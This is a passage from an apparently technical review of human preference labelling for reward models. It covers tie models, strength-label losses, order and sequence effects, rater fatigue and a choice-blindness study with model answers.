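With only three responses, the model has one boundary on each side, at −α and α. The statisticians Rao and Kupper published this version in 1967. In terms of the strengths π of the Bradley–Terry model, it is

P(A wins) = π(A) / (π(A) + e^α π(B)) = σ(gap − α)

P(tie) = (e^(2α) − 1) · σ(gap − α) · σ(−gap − α)

Davidson proposed a different rule in 1970. It treats the tie as a third competitor, whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

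P(A wins) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B) + ν√(π(A)π(B)))

P(tie) = ν√(π(A)π(B)) / (π(A) + π(B) + ν√(π(A)π(B)))

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) rewrites both rules as functions of the difference between two reward scores, so either can replace the Bradley–Terry model when a language model trains directly on preference pairs.

The two rules differ most on easy pairs. With α = 0.5 and ν = 0.65, both predict ties on 24% of evenly matched pairs. At a gap of 4, Rao and Kupper's rule predicts ties on 2% of pairs and Davidson's on 8%.

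The two rules also differ in whether a collector can safely discard ties. Under Davidson's rule, the odds of A against B among the decided judgments still follow the Bradley–Terry model, so an ordinary fit to them gives the right gap. Under Rao and Kupper's rule, the same fit overstates the gap. With α = 0.5 and a true gap of 1, A wins 62% of all judgments and B wins 18%, which gives a fitted gap of 1.23. This happens because the discarded trials are the ones with small felt differences, on which B would have won relatively often. Bai and colleagues' practice of dropping the weakest preferences would inflate the fitted gaps in the same way if their workers judged by boundaries.

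### Forcing a choice or allowing a tie

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which annotators chose among six degrees of preference and could not call two answers equally good. They wanted to keep annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences. The argument against this design is that people who feel no difference must still choose, and will fall back on habit.

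Under the threshold model, if a rater has such a habit and clicks left whenever the felt difference lies between −α and α, A wins with probability σ(gap + α) when it is on the left and σ(gap − α) when it is on the right. This is the equation for a position offset with b = α. A measured position offset may therefore be a hidden tie zone, and forced-choice data cannot distinguish the two.

We can also use the model to compare how much statistical information a single judgment gives about a gap close to zero. In the figures below, a forced choice by a rater who follows even the faintest felt difference scores 100. If another kind of judgment scores 119, then 100 judgments of that kind give as much information as 119 of those forced choices.

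| Response format | What the rater does | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Follows the felt difference, however small | 100 |
| Tie option | Calls a third of equal pairs ties | 119 |
| Tie option | Calls 80% of equal pairs ties | 65 |
| Forced choice | Guesses on the third that would have been ties | 79 |
| Forced choice | Guesses on the 80% that would have been ties | 13 |

Choosing ties loses information only when raters do so for more than about 62% of equal pairs. Below that rate, the tie option helps because it separates faint differences from clear ones. For raters who habitually choose ties, forcing a choice is better only if they can still do better than chance when forced.

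Wang and colleagues' data offer some evidence that people can. Their annotators first scored each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale. In 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still agreed on a preference. But a five-point scale is coarse, so the answers in many of these pairs may have felt clearly different. Some of the agreement could also come from a shared habit of choosing the second answer, which won slightly more often than the first in the dataset.

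Forcing a choice didn't remove ties from the dataset either. In 22% of the tasks, annotators disagreed about which response was better and their average rating rounded to zero. Wang and colleagues discarded these pairs before training. To test whether forced choices carry information, a collector could offer "about equal" and then ask everyone who chose it which response they would pick if they had to. If those picks match other people's choices no better than chance, they are guesses.

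### When the target becomes rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) showed that the boundary of a category can move when examples of it become rare. In the first of seven studies, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each, and decided whether each was blue. After 200 trials, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6% for one group, while the other group's mixture stayed the same. By the last 200 trials, the first group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue. The second group's judgments hardly changed.

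The effect persisted when participants knew that blue dots would definitely become rarer, when the experimenters told them to be consistent, and when that instruction came with an offer of money for doing so. Making blue dots more common had the opposite effect. In other studies, people judged 800 computer-generated faces as threatening or not, and 240 research proposals as ethical or not. When threatening faces became rare, people saw more threat in neutral ones, and when unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

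This contradicts a long line of research on visual search, which found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, as in breast screening, where cancer may be present on only 0.5% of images. *How one block of trials influences the next* attributes this effect largely, but not entirely, to a stricter criterion. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that feedback determines which effect occurs. In a preregistered experiment, 51 people judged blue and purple dots both with and without feedback after every response. In each condition, the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10% after 200 of the 600 trials. People began to call more dots blue without feedback, as in the 2018 studies, but fewer dots blue with it. Sensitivity was largely unchanged in both conditions, so the criterion had moved.

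Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they say "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms. A second experiment, with 48 people judging whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the feedback condition did not widen their criterion afterwards and seemed to keep the strict one they had learned.

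All these people judged single items, so applying the results to preference labels is an inference. But "much better" also depends on a boundary, and raters rarely learn whether a label was right, much like the people who got no feedback. Suppose a project compares successive models that become more alike, and the typical gap falls from 3 to 2. A rater whose boundary for "much better" stays at 3 will use that label on 50% of such pairs at first and 27% later. If the boundary drifts down to 2, the share stays at 50%, and nobody can tell from the labels that the models have converged. Mixing a fixed set of old pairs into each new batch would reveal the drift.

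The boundary between preferring A and preferring B is less likely to move. Randomizing which response appears on the left keeps "left is better" and "right is better" about equally common, so neither becomes rare. A project that always shows the stronger model's response on the left loses this protection.

### Reading and listening

The way answers are presented can also change how people report preferences. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 48 people read pairs of answers to 100 prompts from PRISM and 46 others hear them in a synthetic voice. Each person judged about 20 pairs. The two answers came one after the other, and the rater scored each from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers, then chose A, B or a tie.

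When readers chose a winner, their two ratings differed by 41.7 points on average, compared with 27.9 for listeners. Broukhim and colleagues call these averages decision thresholds and conclude that listeners' thresholds are narrower. But the averages also depend on how different the answers feel, so they are not boundaries in the threshold model's sense. If a smaller difference were enough for listeners to abandon a tie, they should have declared fewer ties or given closer ratings to the pairs they did call ties. On the 30 prompts for which the paper compares tie rates, readers called 36% of pairs ties and listeners 34%. Over all the prompts, ratings on tied pairs differed by 3.3 points for readers and 3.9 for listeners. The experiment shows that listeners choose winners with smaller differences in ratings, but it leaves open whether the tie boundary itself moved.

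Under either explanation, using a fixed cutoff to convert ratings into preferences causes problems. Counting every difference of less than 20 points as a tie discards about half of the pairs on which listeners had a preference, but a smaller share of those on which readers had one. The voice may also matter. On another set of 30 prompts, the average difference was 29.3 points with the original voice, 36.7 with a more expressive one and 41.4 for text. The samples were small, so the difference between the two voices could be due to chance.

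The experiment also gives a rare estimate of how many raters an answer needs. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the answers themselves, as opposed to the raters or noise. For one rater it was 0.241 for text and 0.312 for audio, a difference that could be chance. If ρ is the value for one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), which gives:

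| Raters per answer | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Audio | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

By a common convention, 0.5 is moderate and 0.75 is good. Broukhim and colleagues had about nine raters per answer and reached 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio.

These figures apply to scores for single answers, and deciding which of two answers is better is harder. A single rater's scores picked the same winner as the whole panel on only about 60% of prompts, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement rose to 76–78% for the pairs that an AI judge rated furthest apart, so easy pairs need fewer raters.

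This noise also weakens the paper's finding that readers and listeners preferred the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts. On a subset of 30 prompts, two random halves of the readers agreed with each other only 54% of the time. Full panels would agree more than half panels do, but much of the disagreement between reading and listening is probably sampling noise. The rest seems to depend on the prompt. When asked for "an interesting fact about fishes", one model gave three facts and another gave one. Readers preferred the three facts by 82 points to 48, while listeners preferred the single fact by 91 to 58.

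### Putting strength into the loss

Let g be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let m be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The usual reward-model loss, −log σ(g), ignores m and is called the plain loss here. Developers have added the strength label to it in two simple ways:

margin loss = −log σ(g − m)

scaled loss = −m · log σ(g)

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and the label is "much better", the plain loss is 0.13, the margin loss is 1.31 and the scaled loss is 0.38. The margin loss keeps pushing the scores apart until the difference is well above 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as including a strong preference three times in the data.

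In 2024, Wang and colleagues compared all three on 6,766 training pairs. They started either from a 70-billion-parameter language model or from a reward model already trained on helpfulness ratings. The figures are accuracies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, each with an accepted better answer.

| Loss | Starting from the language model | Starting from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5% | 92.7% |
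| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss did better both times, but its advantage has not been consistent. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained smaller models on the same dataset in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026). With a Llama model, the margin loss scored 80.2% and the scaled loss 75.7%. With a Mistral model, the margin loss scored 74.9% and the scaled loss 80.0%.

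Afsharrad and colleagues object that neither loss follows from any account of how people choose a strength label. Nothing in the data supports treating "much better" as a lead of 3 or counting it three times. They instead use the ordered logit model and learn the boundaries and scores together by maximizing the probability of the observed labels. The method needs a penalty on large boundaries. If the scores already place every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all scores and boundaries by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss, so without a penalty they would grow forever.

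The version with symmetric boundaries did best on average, as expected if answers appear in random order. Its lead was modest. It had the highest overall accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons, which covered three language models, two datasets and two benchmarks, with a single random seed. The paper also reports that the average size of the model's mistakes, measured in score points, was 87% smaller than with plain training. But the penalty holds down one model's scores and not the other's, so their score points are not the same unit. The number of mistakes is a fairer comparison, and it fell from 433 to 282.

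The HelpSteer2 training set in the paper has 8,677 pairs, about the number one gets by restoring the pairs that Wang and colleagues dropped because the annotators' average was zero. The model treats a zero average as a felt difference near zero. This fits the theory poorly, because no annotator could choose zero, and a zero average often means that some annotators clearly preferred one response and some the other.

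Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong labels. Moving every label one level up or down at random left accuracy on RewardBench almost unchanged, at 84.6% compared with 84.3%. Replacing half the labels with random ones reduced it to 75.7%. They interpret the first result as evidence that learned boundaries absorb annotators' systematic biases. But the shifts were random rather than systematic, and although a shift of one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie, it can't reverse a preference. RewardBench checks only which answer scores higher, so the simplest explanation is that accuracy on it depends on the direction of the labels and hardly at all on their exact strength. To imitate annotators with different styles, the test would have to push all of one person's labels towards the extremes and all of another's towards the middle, which a single set of boundaries can't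 fit.

### Degree or style

Comparing strength labels is informative when they come from the same rater and that rater's boundaries have not moved. Comparisons between raters are much less reliable. Take the two raters from the start of this section and suppose that gaps of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are equally common. The average gap is 0.48 when rater 1 says "A slightly better" and 1.16 when rater 1 says "A much better", but it is 0.93 when rater 2 says "A slightly better". Rater 2's "slightly" is closer to rater 1's "much" than to rater 1's "slightly", yet the margin and scaled losses would treat the two raters' "slightly" as identical.

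Real annotators differ considerably. Wang and colleagues measured agreement on direction and strength with a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.489 for the raw labels and rose to 0.878 after they kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, dropped pairs where even those three were far apart, and dropped the zeros. Selecting labels for their similarity is bound to raise agreement, so the higher figure is weak evidence that annotators use the scale in the same way.

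A collector can separate how raters use the labels from how much the answers differ by assigning pairs to raters at random and recording who gave each label. Over many pairs, each rater then sees about the same mixture of gaps between answers, so large differences in how often raters say "much better" must come mostly from their boundaries or their noise. Fitting separate boundaries for each rater, with common scores for the answers, uses the strength labels without assuming that the words mean the same to everyone. For raters with only a few dozen labels, the boundary estimates will need to draw on the group's average.

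Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, avoid verbal labels for strength of preference. They propose showing an annotator two pairs of responses, with a preference already marked in each, and asking which preference is stronger. An answer such as "A over B is stronger than C over D" indicates that the first gap is larger, and the annotator can give it without deciding where "much better" begins. In their main experiment, they derived these answers from existing AI ratings and trained a small language model on them. Its outputs beat those of a model trained without strength information 62.4% of the time, compared with 61.3% for a model that used the ratings directly as margins. When an AI model compared the preferences directly, the figures were 62.2% and 56.9%. Chittepu and colleagues did not test human annotators, who would have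 to keep four responses in mind at once.

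## Laboratory experiments on order, sequence and fatigue

In the equation for a forced choice, the favoured position adds a constant b to the score gap, and the noise scale s is the same in both orders. Psychophysicists have tested both assumptions with weights, tones and lights, and neither holds in general. Their experiments also show that earlier trials influence later ones and that performance falls during long sessions. Most of the stimuli lasted about a second or less, so the results may not apply directly to people who read two long answers.

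### Identical items that seem different

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century, noticed that people who compare two identical items one after the other often judge one to be greater. He called this the time-order error. The error is positive if people overestimate the first item and negative if they overestimate the second. Negative errors are more common. A time-order error moves the midpoint of the psychometric function sideways, as b does.

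Hellström, Patching and Rammsayer (2020), in *Sensation weighting in duration discrimination*, recount a long dispute about the cause of the error. For decades, many psychologists attributed it to a habit of giving one response more often than the other. If they were right, the error should depend on the wording of the question. But it hardly changed when experimenters asked whether the first item was greater or less than the second, instead of whether the second was greater or less than the first. Most researchers now think that the items really do seem different. A minority still attributes the error to judgment bias, especially guessing by people who can't decide (the hidden tie zone described in the previous section).

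The cause of the bias matters when collecting preference data because a new screen layout might correct a rater's habit of clicking on one side, but it would not stop an answer from seeming better because the rater read it last.

### When order changes sensitivity

In 1899 Lillie Martin and Georg Müller reported a different effect of order. People lifted two weights, a fixed standard and one that varied, and judged more accurately when the standard came first. Psychologists now call a difference of this kind the Type B effect. It changes the slope of the psychometric function, whereas the time-order error changes the midpoint.

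*Order effects in stimulus discrimination challenge established models of comparative judgement* (Ellinghaus, Bausenhart and colleagues, 2024) combined the experiments that reported a separate threshold for each order. It expressed the difference between the two thresholds in units of the spread between people. A negative value means that people needed a smaller difference between the stimuli to tell them apart when the standard came first.

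| Judgment | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Duration, all studies | −0.61 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| Duration, standard longer than half a second | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.48 |
| Duration, standard shorter than half a second | −0.23 | −0.51 to 0.05 |
| Other properties, such as brightness and line length | −0.86 | −1.07 to −0.65 |

The last row is based on only six studies. Researchers who found no effect of order may also have been less likely to report the two thresholds separately, which would make the averages too large. Some critics argue that the effect is an artefact of fitting the wrong curve or leaving out the lapse rate. Ellinghaus and colleagues think this unlikely, because the studies used many different methods of analysis.

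The effect is a problem for Thurstone's law and for signal detection theory. In both, the person subtracts one impression from the other, so a difference of 10 grams should be equally easy to notice in either order. One explanation is that people don't compare the second item with the first item alone. They compare it with an internal reference that mixes the first item with what they remember from earlier trials:

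reference = g · (previous reference) + (1 − g) · (first item)

Suppose g is 0.4, the standard weighs 100 grams and the reference has settled at 100 grams. If the standard comes first and a 110-gram weight second, the reference stays at 100 grams and the felt difference is 10 grams. If the 110-gram weight comes first, the reference rises to 106 grams and the felt difference shrinks to 6 grams.

### Opposite results from similar experiments

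An internal reference also explains why the direction of an order effect can change between experiments. In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (2014), Raviv, Lieder and colleagues asked people which of two tones was higher. One tone was always a standard of 1,000 hertz. The other was higher on some trials and lower on others for one group of 152 people, and always higher for a second group of 49.

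The first group did better when the standard came first, and the second group did better when it came second. To see how this can happen, suppose the remembered first tone moves 40% of the way towards the average of past tones, and the actual difference on a trial is 40 hertz. Past tones average about 1,000 hertz in the first group. They average more in the second, say 1,030 hertz, because the other tone is always higher than the standard and the early trials use large differences.

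| Other tone | Felt difference, standard first | Felt difference, standard second | Observed accuracy, standard first | Observed accuracy, standard second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or lower | 40 | 24 | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| Always higher | 28 | 36 | 75.5% | 83.9% |

The felt differences are illustrative, but the accuracies come from the experiment. In the first group, the median person's threshold was about half as large when the standard came first. Raviv and colleagues then tested the explanation more strictly by taking the influence of past tones from an earlier experiment with 150 other people and fitting only each person's noise to the new data. The resulting model accounted for both biases. This is stronger evidence than a good fit from a model with many free parameters, which might have fitted almost any pattern.

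Two collectors could measure opposite order effects in equally good raters because their datasets contained different mixtures of answers. An offset measured in a pilot study may not apply to a project that compares stronger models.

### Sensation weighting

The psychologist Åke Hellström generalised the internal reference to both items. In the sensation-weighting model, each item has its own weight w and its own reference level R:

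felt difference = u · {[w₁x₁ + (1 − w₁)R₁] − [w₂x₂ + (1 − w₂)R₂]} + b

Here x₁ and x₂ are the subjective values of the first and second items, u sets the scale, and b is a constant judgment bias. The internal-reference model corresponds to the special case in which w₂ is 1. If both reference levels equal R and both items have the same value x, the equation reduces to

felt difference = u · (w₂ − w₁) · (R − x) + b

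With unequal weights, the order effect therefore depends on how good the two answers are overall. In the table, w₁ = 0.6, w₂ = 0.9, u = 1, R = 0 and b = 0, with logistic noise of scale 1. The last column shows the result of adding a constant of 0.6 in favour of the first answer, which is the right correction when both answers are good.

| Value of both answers | First answer chosen | First answer chosen after the constant correction |
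|---|---|---|
| 2 (both good) | 35% | 50% |
| 0 (both average) | 50% | 65% |
| −2 (both poor) | 65% | 77% |

No constant can correct all three rows. If good and poor pairs are equally common, the first answer wins half the time overall, so a check of the totals would show no order effect.

Showing the same pair in both orders solves the problem. Suppose A is worth 2 and B is worth 1. The log-odds of choosing A are 0.3 when A comes first and 1.2 when it comes second, which average 0.75. For a poor pair worth −1 and −2, the log-odds are 1.2 and 0.3, which also average 0.75. The averaged estimate is always the true gap multiplied by the average weight, so gaps keep their proportions at every level of quality. If each pair appears in only one order, the analyst has to let the offset vary with the average quality of the two answers. Choices between answers to the same request reveal only the difference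 in quality, so the average quality has to come from another source, such as ratings of single answers.

Hellström's evidence for the model began with a loudness experiment that used 16 combinations of duration and pause. Hellström fitted two weights and a separate constant for each combination, and the constants followed almost exactly from the weights. Deriving them from the weights, as the model does, cut the number of parameters from 49 to 36, while the unexplained variance rose only from 3.50% to 4.94%. The reference levels were 67.4 and 68.2 decibels, a little below the sounds' average of 69.75. When the reference level is low and the second weight is heavier, the second item seems greater on average, which is the usual time-order error.

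In the 2020 experiments, students compared two time intervals, and the standard interval lasted between a tenth of a second and a full second. The first two experiments used a single standard in each block of trials. In the third, Hellström and colleagues mixed two standards within a block. They predicted that this would shift the reference level of the first interval and therefore the time-order error, and the error shifted as predicted.

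They also found that with short standards, people were more sensitive to changes in the first interval than in the second. This is possible under the sensation-weighting model but not under the internal-reference model. Ellinghaus and colleagues are not convinced that this reversal is general. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from very short intervals, and some attempts to reproduce it outside Hellström's laboratory failed.

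Neither model has a parameter for returning to an earlier stimulus. Unlike a listener who hears a tone once, a rater can reread the first answer, which should make the two weights more equal. But the rater may also have to remember several minutes of reading, and impressions of a long text may fade more than impressions of a tone, which would make the weights less equal. Following the model, researchers could test which influence is larger by comparing the position effect among pairs of good answers with the effect among pairs of poor ones.

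A common design compares every new model with the same baseline model, which serves much like the laboratory's fixed standard. If the second answer has the larger weight, differences between the new models will show up more clearly when the baseline comes first. With the weights above, they would be 1.5 times as large as when it comes second. But the offset can't be detected from a single order, so using both orders is still safer.

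### Choosing the first or the second

Order also influences preferences for things that have no measurable standard. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) showed 123 people two salespeople or two teams, one after the other, for 30 seconds each. The participants then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort names or faces together with words like "best" and "worst". They associated the first option more strongly with "better". When asked directly which one they preferred, they showed no effect of order.

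In a second experiment, 207 people at a Boston train station chose between two similar pieces of bubble gum. Among those told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it. Carney and Banaji conclude that the first item has an advantage in automatic judgments, which deliberation can override. The gum experiment supports the advantage in quick choices, because 62% differs reliably from half. It doesn't establish that deliberation overrides the advantage, because the difference between 62% and 51% could easily be chance in groups of this size (p is about 0.11).

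Preference labels are deliberate reports, so these results give little reason to expect careful raters to strongly favor the first answer, though there is more reason to expect it of raters who hurry.

Monkeys showed the opposite bias. Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, offered two monkeys different amounts of two juices over 241 sessions. On some trials both offers appeared together, and on others they appeared one after the other. Sequential offers had three effects on the monkeys' choices:

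- The choice curve became flatter, so the monkeys were less sensitive to the amounts.
- They favoured whichever offer came second.
- They chose the juice they generally preferred even more often than the amounts justified.

Recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in valuing options, suggested that these effects arise at different stages. The flatter curve coincided with weaker signals of each offer's value, though the statistical evidence was borderline. The advantage of the second offer appeared only when the monkeys compared the two values. If so, coming second didn't make the monkeys value a juice more, and the bias sometimes led them to choose the juice they valued less.

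The flatter curve may be the more important result for preference data. Two short answers side by side are like the simultaneous offers, because a rater can look from one to the other, while two long answers that need scrolling are more like the sequential offers. Raters would then be less sensitive to the same difference in quality when the answers are long. Shi and colleagues fitted parallel curves to the two orders, so their analysis could not show whether order also changed the slope.

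Several differences between the experiments could explain why people favoured the first item and monkeys the second. People's bias towards the first item appeared in fast or indirect measures. The monkeys had to hold the first offer in memory while the second was still fresh. Timing can also reverse the direction of the order effect. In Hellström's loudness experiments, the first sound had more weight in the judgement when the sounds were brief and close together.

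Different weights alone can't explain every order effect, however. If the first item simply counted for more, people should favour it in an attractive pair and reject it in an unattractive one. Carney and Banaji tested this with photographs of two men convicted of the same violent crimes. In an association test, 31 people linked the first man more strongly with being "better for parole". This looks like a general advantage for whatever comes first, unless people were comparing the men with other prisoners, which would make the pair not especially unattractive. With so many possible influences, a collector can't look up the direction of the bias and correct for it in advance, but has to estimate it from the project's own data.

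### One judgment influences the next

Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, studied whether liking one picture changes how much people like the next. They had a separate group rate 150 artistic photographs, then sorted some of them into liked, neutral and less liked. Next, 16 students rated each neutral photograph twice, once straight after a liked photograph and once straight after a less liked one. Their ratings were 0.14 standard deviations higher after a liked photograph. With faces, the difference was 0.23.

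Part of this effect could come from hand movement, since someone who has just pressed a key at the high end of the scale may stay near it. To rule this out, Chang and colleagues had 24 other students look at the first photograph without rating it. The students pressed a key only if a red dot appeared, and the analysis excluded the trials with a dot. A neutral mask then covered the screen for half a second before the second photograph. The difference was 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as in the original experiment. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), so it is modest evidence that the first photograph changed how much people liked the second, and not only their responses.

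When people answered only "prefer" or "don't prefer", the effect was very small. They preferred neutral photographs 51% of the time after a liked photograph and 49% after a less liked one.

All these people judged one picture at a time. In a forced choice, a good previous pair might raise the rater's liking for both of the next answers equally. The difference in liking between them would then stay the same, and so would the probability of choosing either one, which is an advantage of pairwise choices over ratings. If the effect faded while the rater read, however, it would not cancel, because the answer read first would benefit more.

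In the sensation-weighting model, a run of good answers could also affect the next choice by raising the rater's reference level, R. With the weights used earlier, raising R from 0 to 1 would make the rater choose the first of two average answers 57% of the time instead of 50%. The sequence of pairs would then produce an order effect that changes during the session. Randomising the order of answers within each pair prevents this effect from consistently favouring one model. Randomising the sequence of pairs separately for each rater prevents the same request from always following the same unusually good or bad pair.

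There is little evidence on long texts. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that found sequence effects in essay ratings and in judgments of sports performances and prices. Essays are the closest of these to model answers, but graders score essays one at a time rather than in pairs.

### Performance over a long session

During the Second World War, the British air force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Norman Mackworth simulated their work with a clock hand that moved in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours. They missed many more double jumps after the first half-hour than at the start, and their performance declined more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

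Signal detection theory offers two explanations for the missed signals, and lapses of attention are a third. The three would affect a forced choice quite differently.

| What changes | Effect in a detection task | Effect in a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity falls | Fewer hits, more false alarms | More errors on close pairs; easy pairs suffer less |
| The criterion for "yes" becomes stricter | Fewer hits, fewer false alarms | None, because there is no "yes" or "no" |
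| Lapses become more common | Fewer hits, fewer false alarms | Random or habitual choices, even on easy pairs |

If raters can declare ties or grade the strength of a preference, their boundaries may also move, as the previous section described.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of argument about which explanation is right. The disagreement began with the first studies. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became stricter, while Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they became less sensitive. Mackworth and Taylor found the loss of sensitivity even in a forced choice, where a stricter criterion can't be the cause. Apart from the forced choice, their task of noticing a brief pause in a moving clock hand had little in common with comparing texts.

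Parasuraman proposed in the 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer must compare each one with a remembered standard. See and colleagues later analysed 138 experimental conditions and found losses more widely. Nearly all the conditions showed some loss, and the average was 0.71 in standardised units. Only four conditions presented letters, digits or other symbols at a slow pace, and these would be the most similar to reading.

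Much of the apparent loss of sensitivity may also be an artefact. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that most vigilance tasks produce almost no false alarms, so the number can hardly fall. Suppose an observer's sensitivity is 3.5 throughout, but the criterion moves from 3.0 to 3.5 above the centre of the no-signal curve. Hits fall from 69% to 50%. In 200 trials without a signal, the expected number of false alarms is below 0.3 at either criterion, so the experimenter will probably count none. A rate of zero has no position on the bell curve, so analysts often enter half a false alarm instead. The estimated sensitivity then falls from 3.31 to 2.81, although the real sensitivity is unchanged.

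Thomson and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making false alarms more common. People watched a stream of words and responded to four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easier to confuse with the targets. This group seemed to lose sensitivity over time when the researchers counted all the responses, but when they compared only the four-legged animals with the confusing ones, sensitivity held steady and only the criterion moved. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree.

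Fitting whole psychometric functions separates the explanations better because it estimates lapses directly. The first study to do this found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies with the same method found reliable evidence only for the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. This is the most useful result for preference data because it leaves lapses as the best-supported risk in a forced choice. Sensitivity may also fall, but the evidence for this is disputed.

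The time course of Mackworth's decline probably doesn't transfer to preference rating. His observers waited for rare events that they could miss by looking away. A rater has to respond to every pair, usually sets their own pace, and can reread a sentence. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which means monitoring for rare events, from sustained attention, which involves continuous active processing. Rating answers belongs under sustained attention. Timing varies greatly even within vigilance research. In one task, people watch for images that stay on the screen slightly longer than the others, and their performance falls within three minutes. Limiting rating sessions to half an hour because of Mackworth's curve would mean relying on a number from a different kind of work.

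Measuring the change in the project itself is more reliable. Easy pairs spread evenly through a session show whether lapses increase, and close pairs repeated early and late show whether answers become less consistent. The assignment of pairs has to be random over time, or harder material at the end will look like fatigue. (Patterns of fatigue and drift in real annotation logs come up in a later section.)

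Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback could reduce or remove the decline in people's performance, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. In another experiment, pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Short breaks are easy to try in preference work, but feedback is harder to provide because most pairs have no right answer.

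### Effort and reward

Collectors can also pay for better attention. The simulation in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, the theory of effort and reward mentioned earlier, indicates roughly how much this might help. The simulated person gave 100 responses at each of 19 stimulus levels. Fitting an ordinary logistic curve with lapses to those responses produced these estimates.

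| Reward for a correct response | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted sensitivity | 7.8 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| Fitted lapse rate λ | 42% | 19% | 6% | 2% |

In the simulation, an eightfold increase in reward doubled sensitivity and nearly eliminated lapses. The units of reward are arbitrary, so a collector can't use the table to decide how much to pay. The simulated person makes errors on easy stimuli because greater precision isn't worth the effort, and these errors appear as lapses in the fitted curve. The simulation doesn't include lapses caused by blinking or inattention.

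The theory assumes that people earn more for correct responses. Someone who receives the same fee for every label would have no financial reason to read carefully, although pride, interest or fear of losing the job may still motivate them. Most preference pairs have no correct response to reward, and paying raters for agreeing with the majority would encourage them to predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own. A bonus for choosing the better answer in easy pairs, where it is undisputed, avoids that problem but gives raters little reason to work harder on close pairs.

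## Experiments with people judging model outputs

A language model's answer has no measured property like the frequency of a tone, so experimenters who study preference judgments have to vary something else. They have secretly replaced the answer a person chose, shown the same pair again, inserted pairs of identical answers, and changed the instructions. These experiments are few, and most are small.

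### Swapping the answer after the choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has swapped the option you chose for another. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then showed them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. The participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested the same kind of swap with model outputs.

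Wu recruited 50 people online and asked each to judge 20 pairs of short answers from the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The two answers appeared side by side. On half the trials, a new page then showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those ten trials, the page showed the answer the participant had rejected. The other answer was hidden, and the page had no "A" or "B" label that might have revealed the swap.

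Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. AI models sorted the justifications by which answer each one described, and Wu checked the sorting by hand.

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this is not the answer the participant chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Describes the answer the participant chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the answer shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
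| Too vague to match either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant was judging answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose an explanation that involved the planet Venus. The next page showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer for "specific and accurate information".

The 91% probably overstates how many people noticed nothing. A justification counted as a detection only if it explicitly mentioned the wrong answer; criticising the displayed answer was not enough. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed and kept quiet, or worked it out only when the questionnaire made them think about it.

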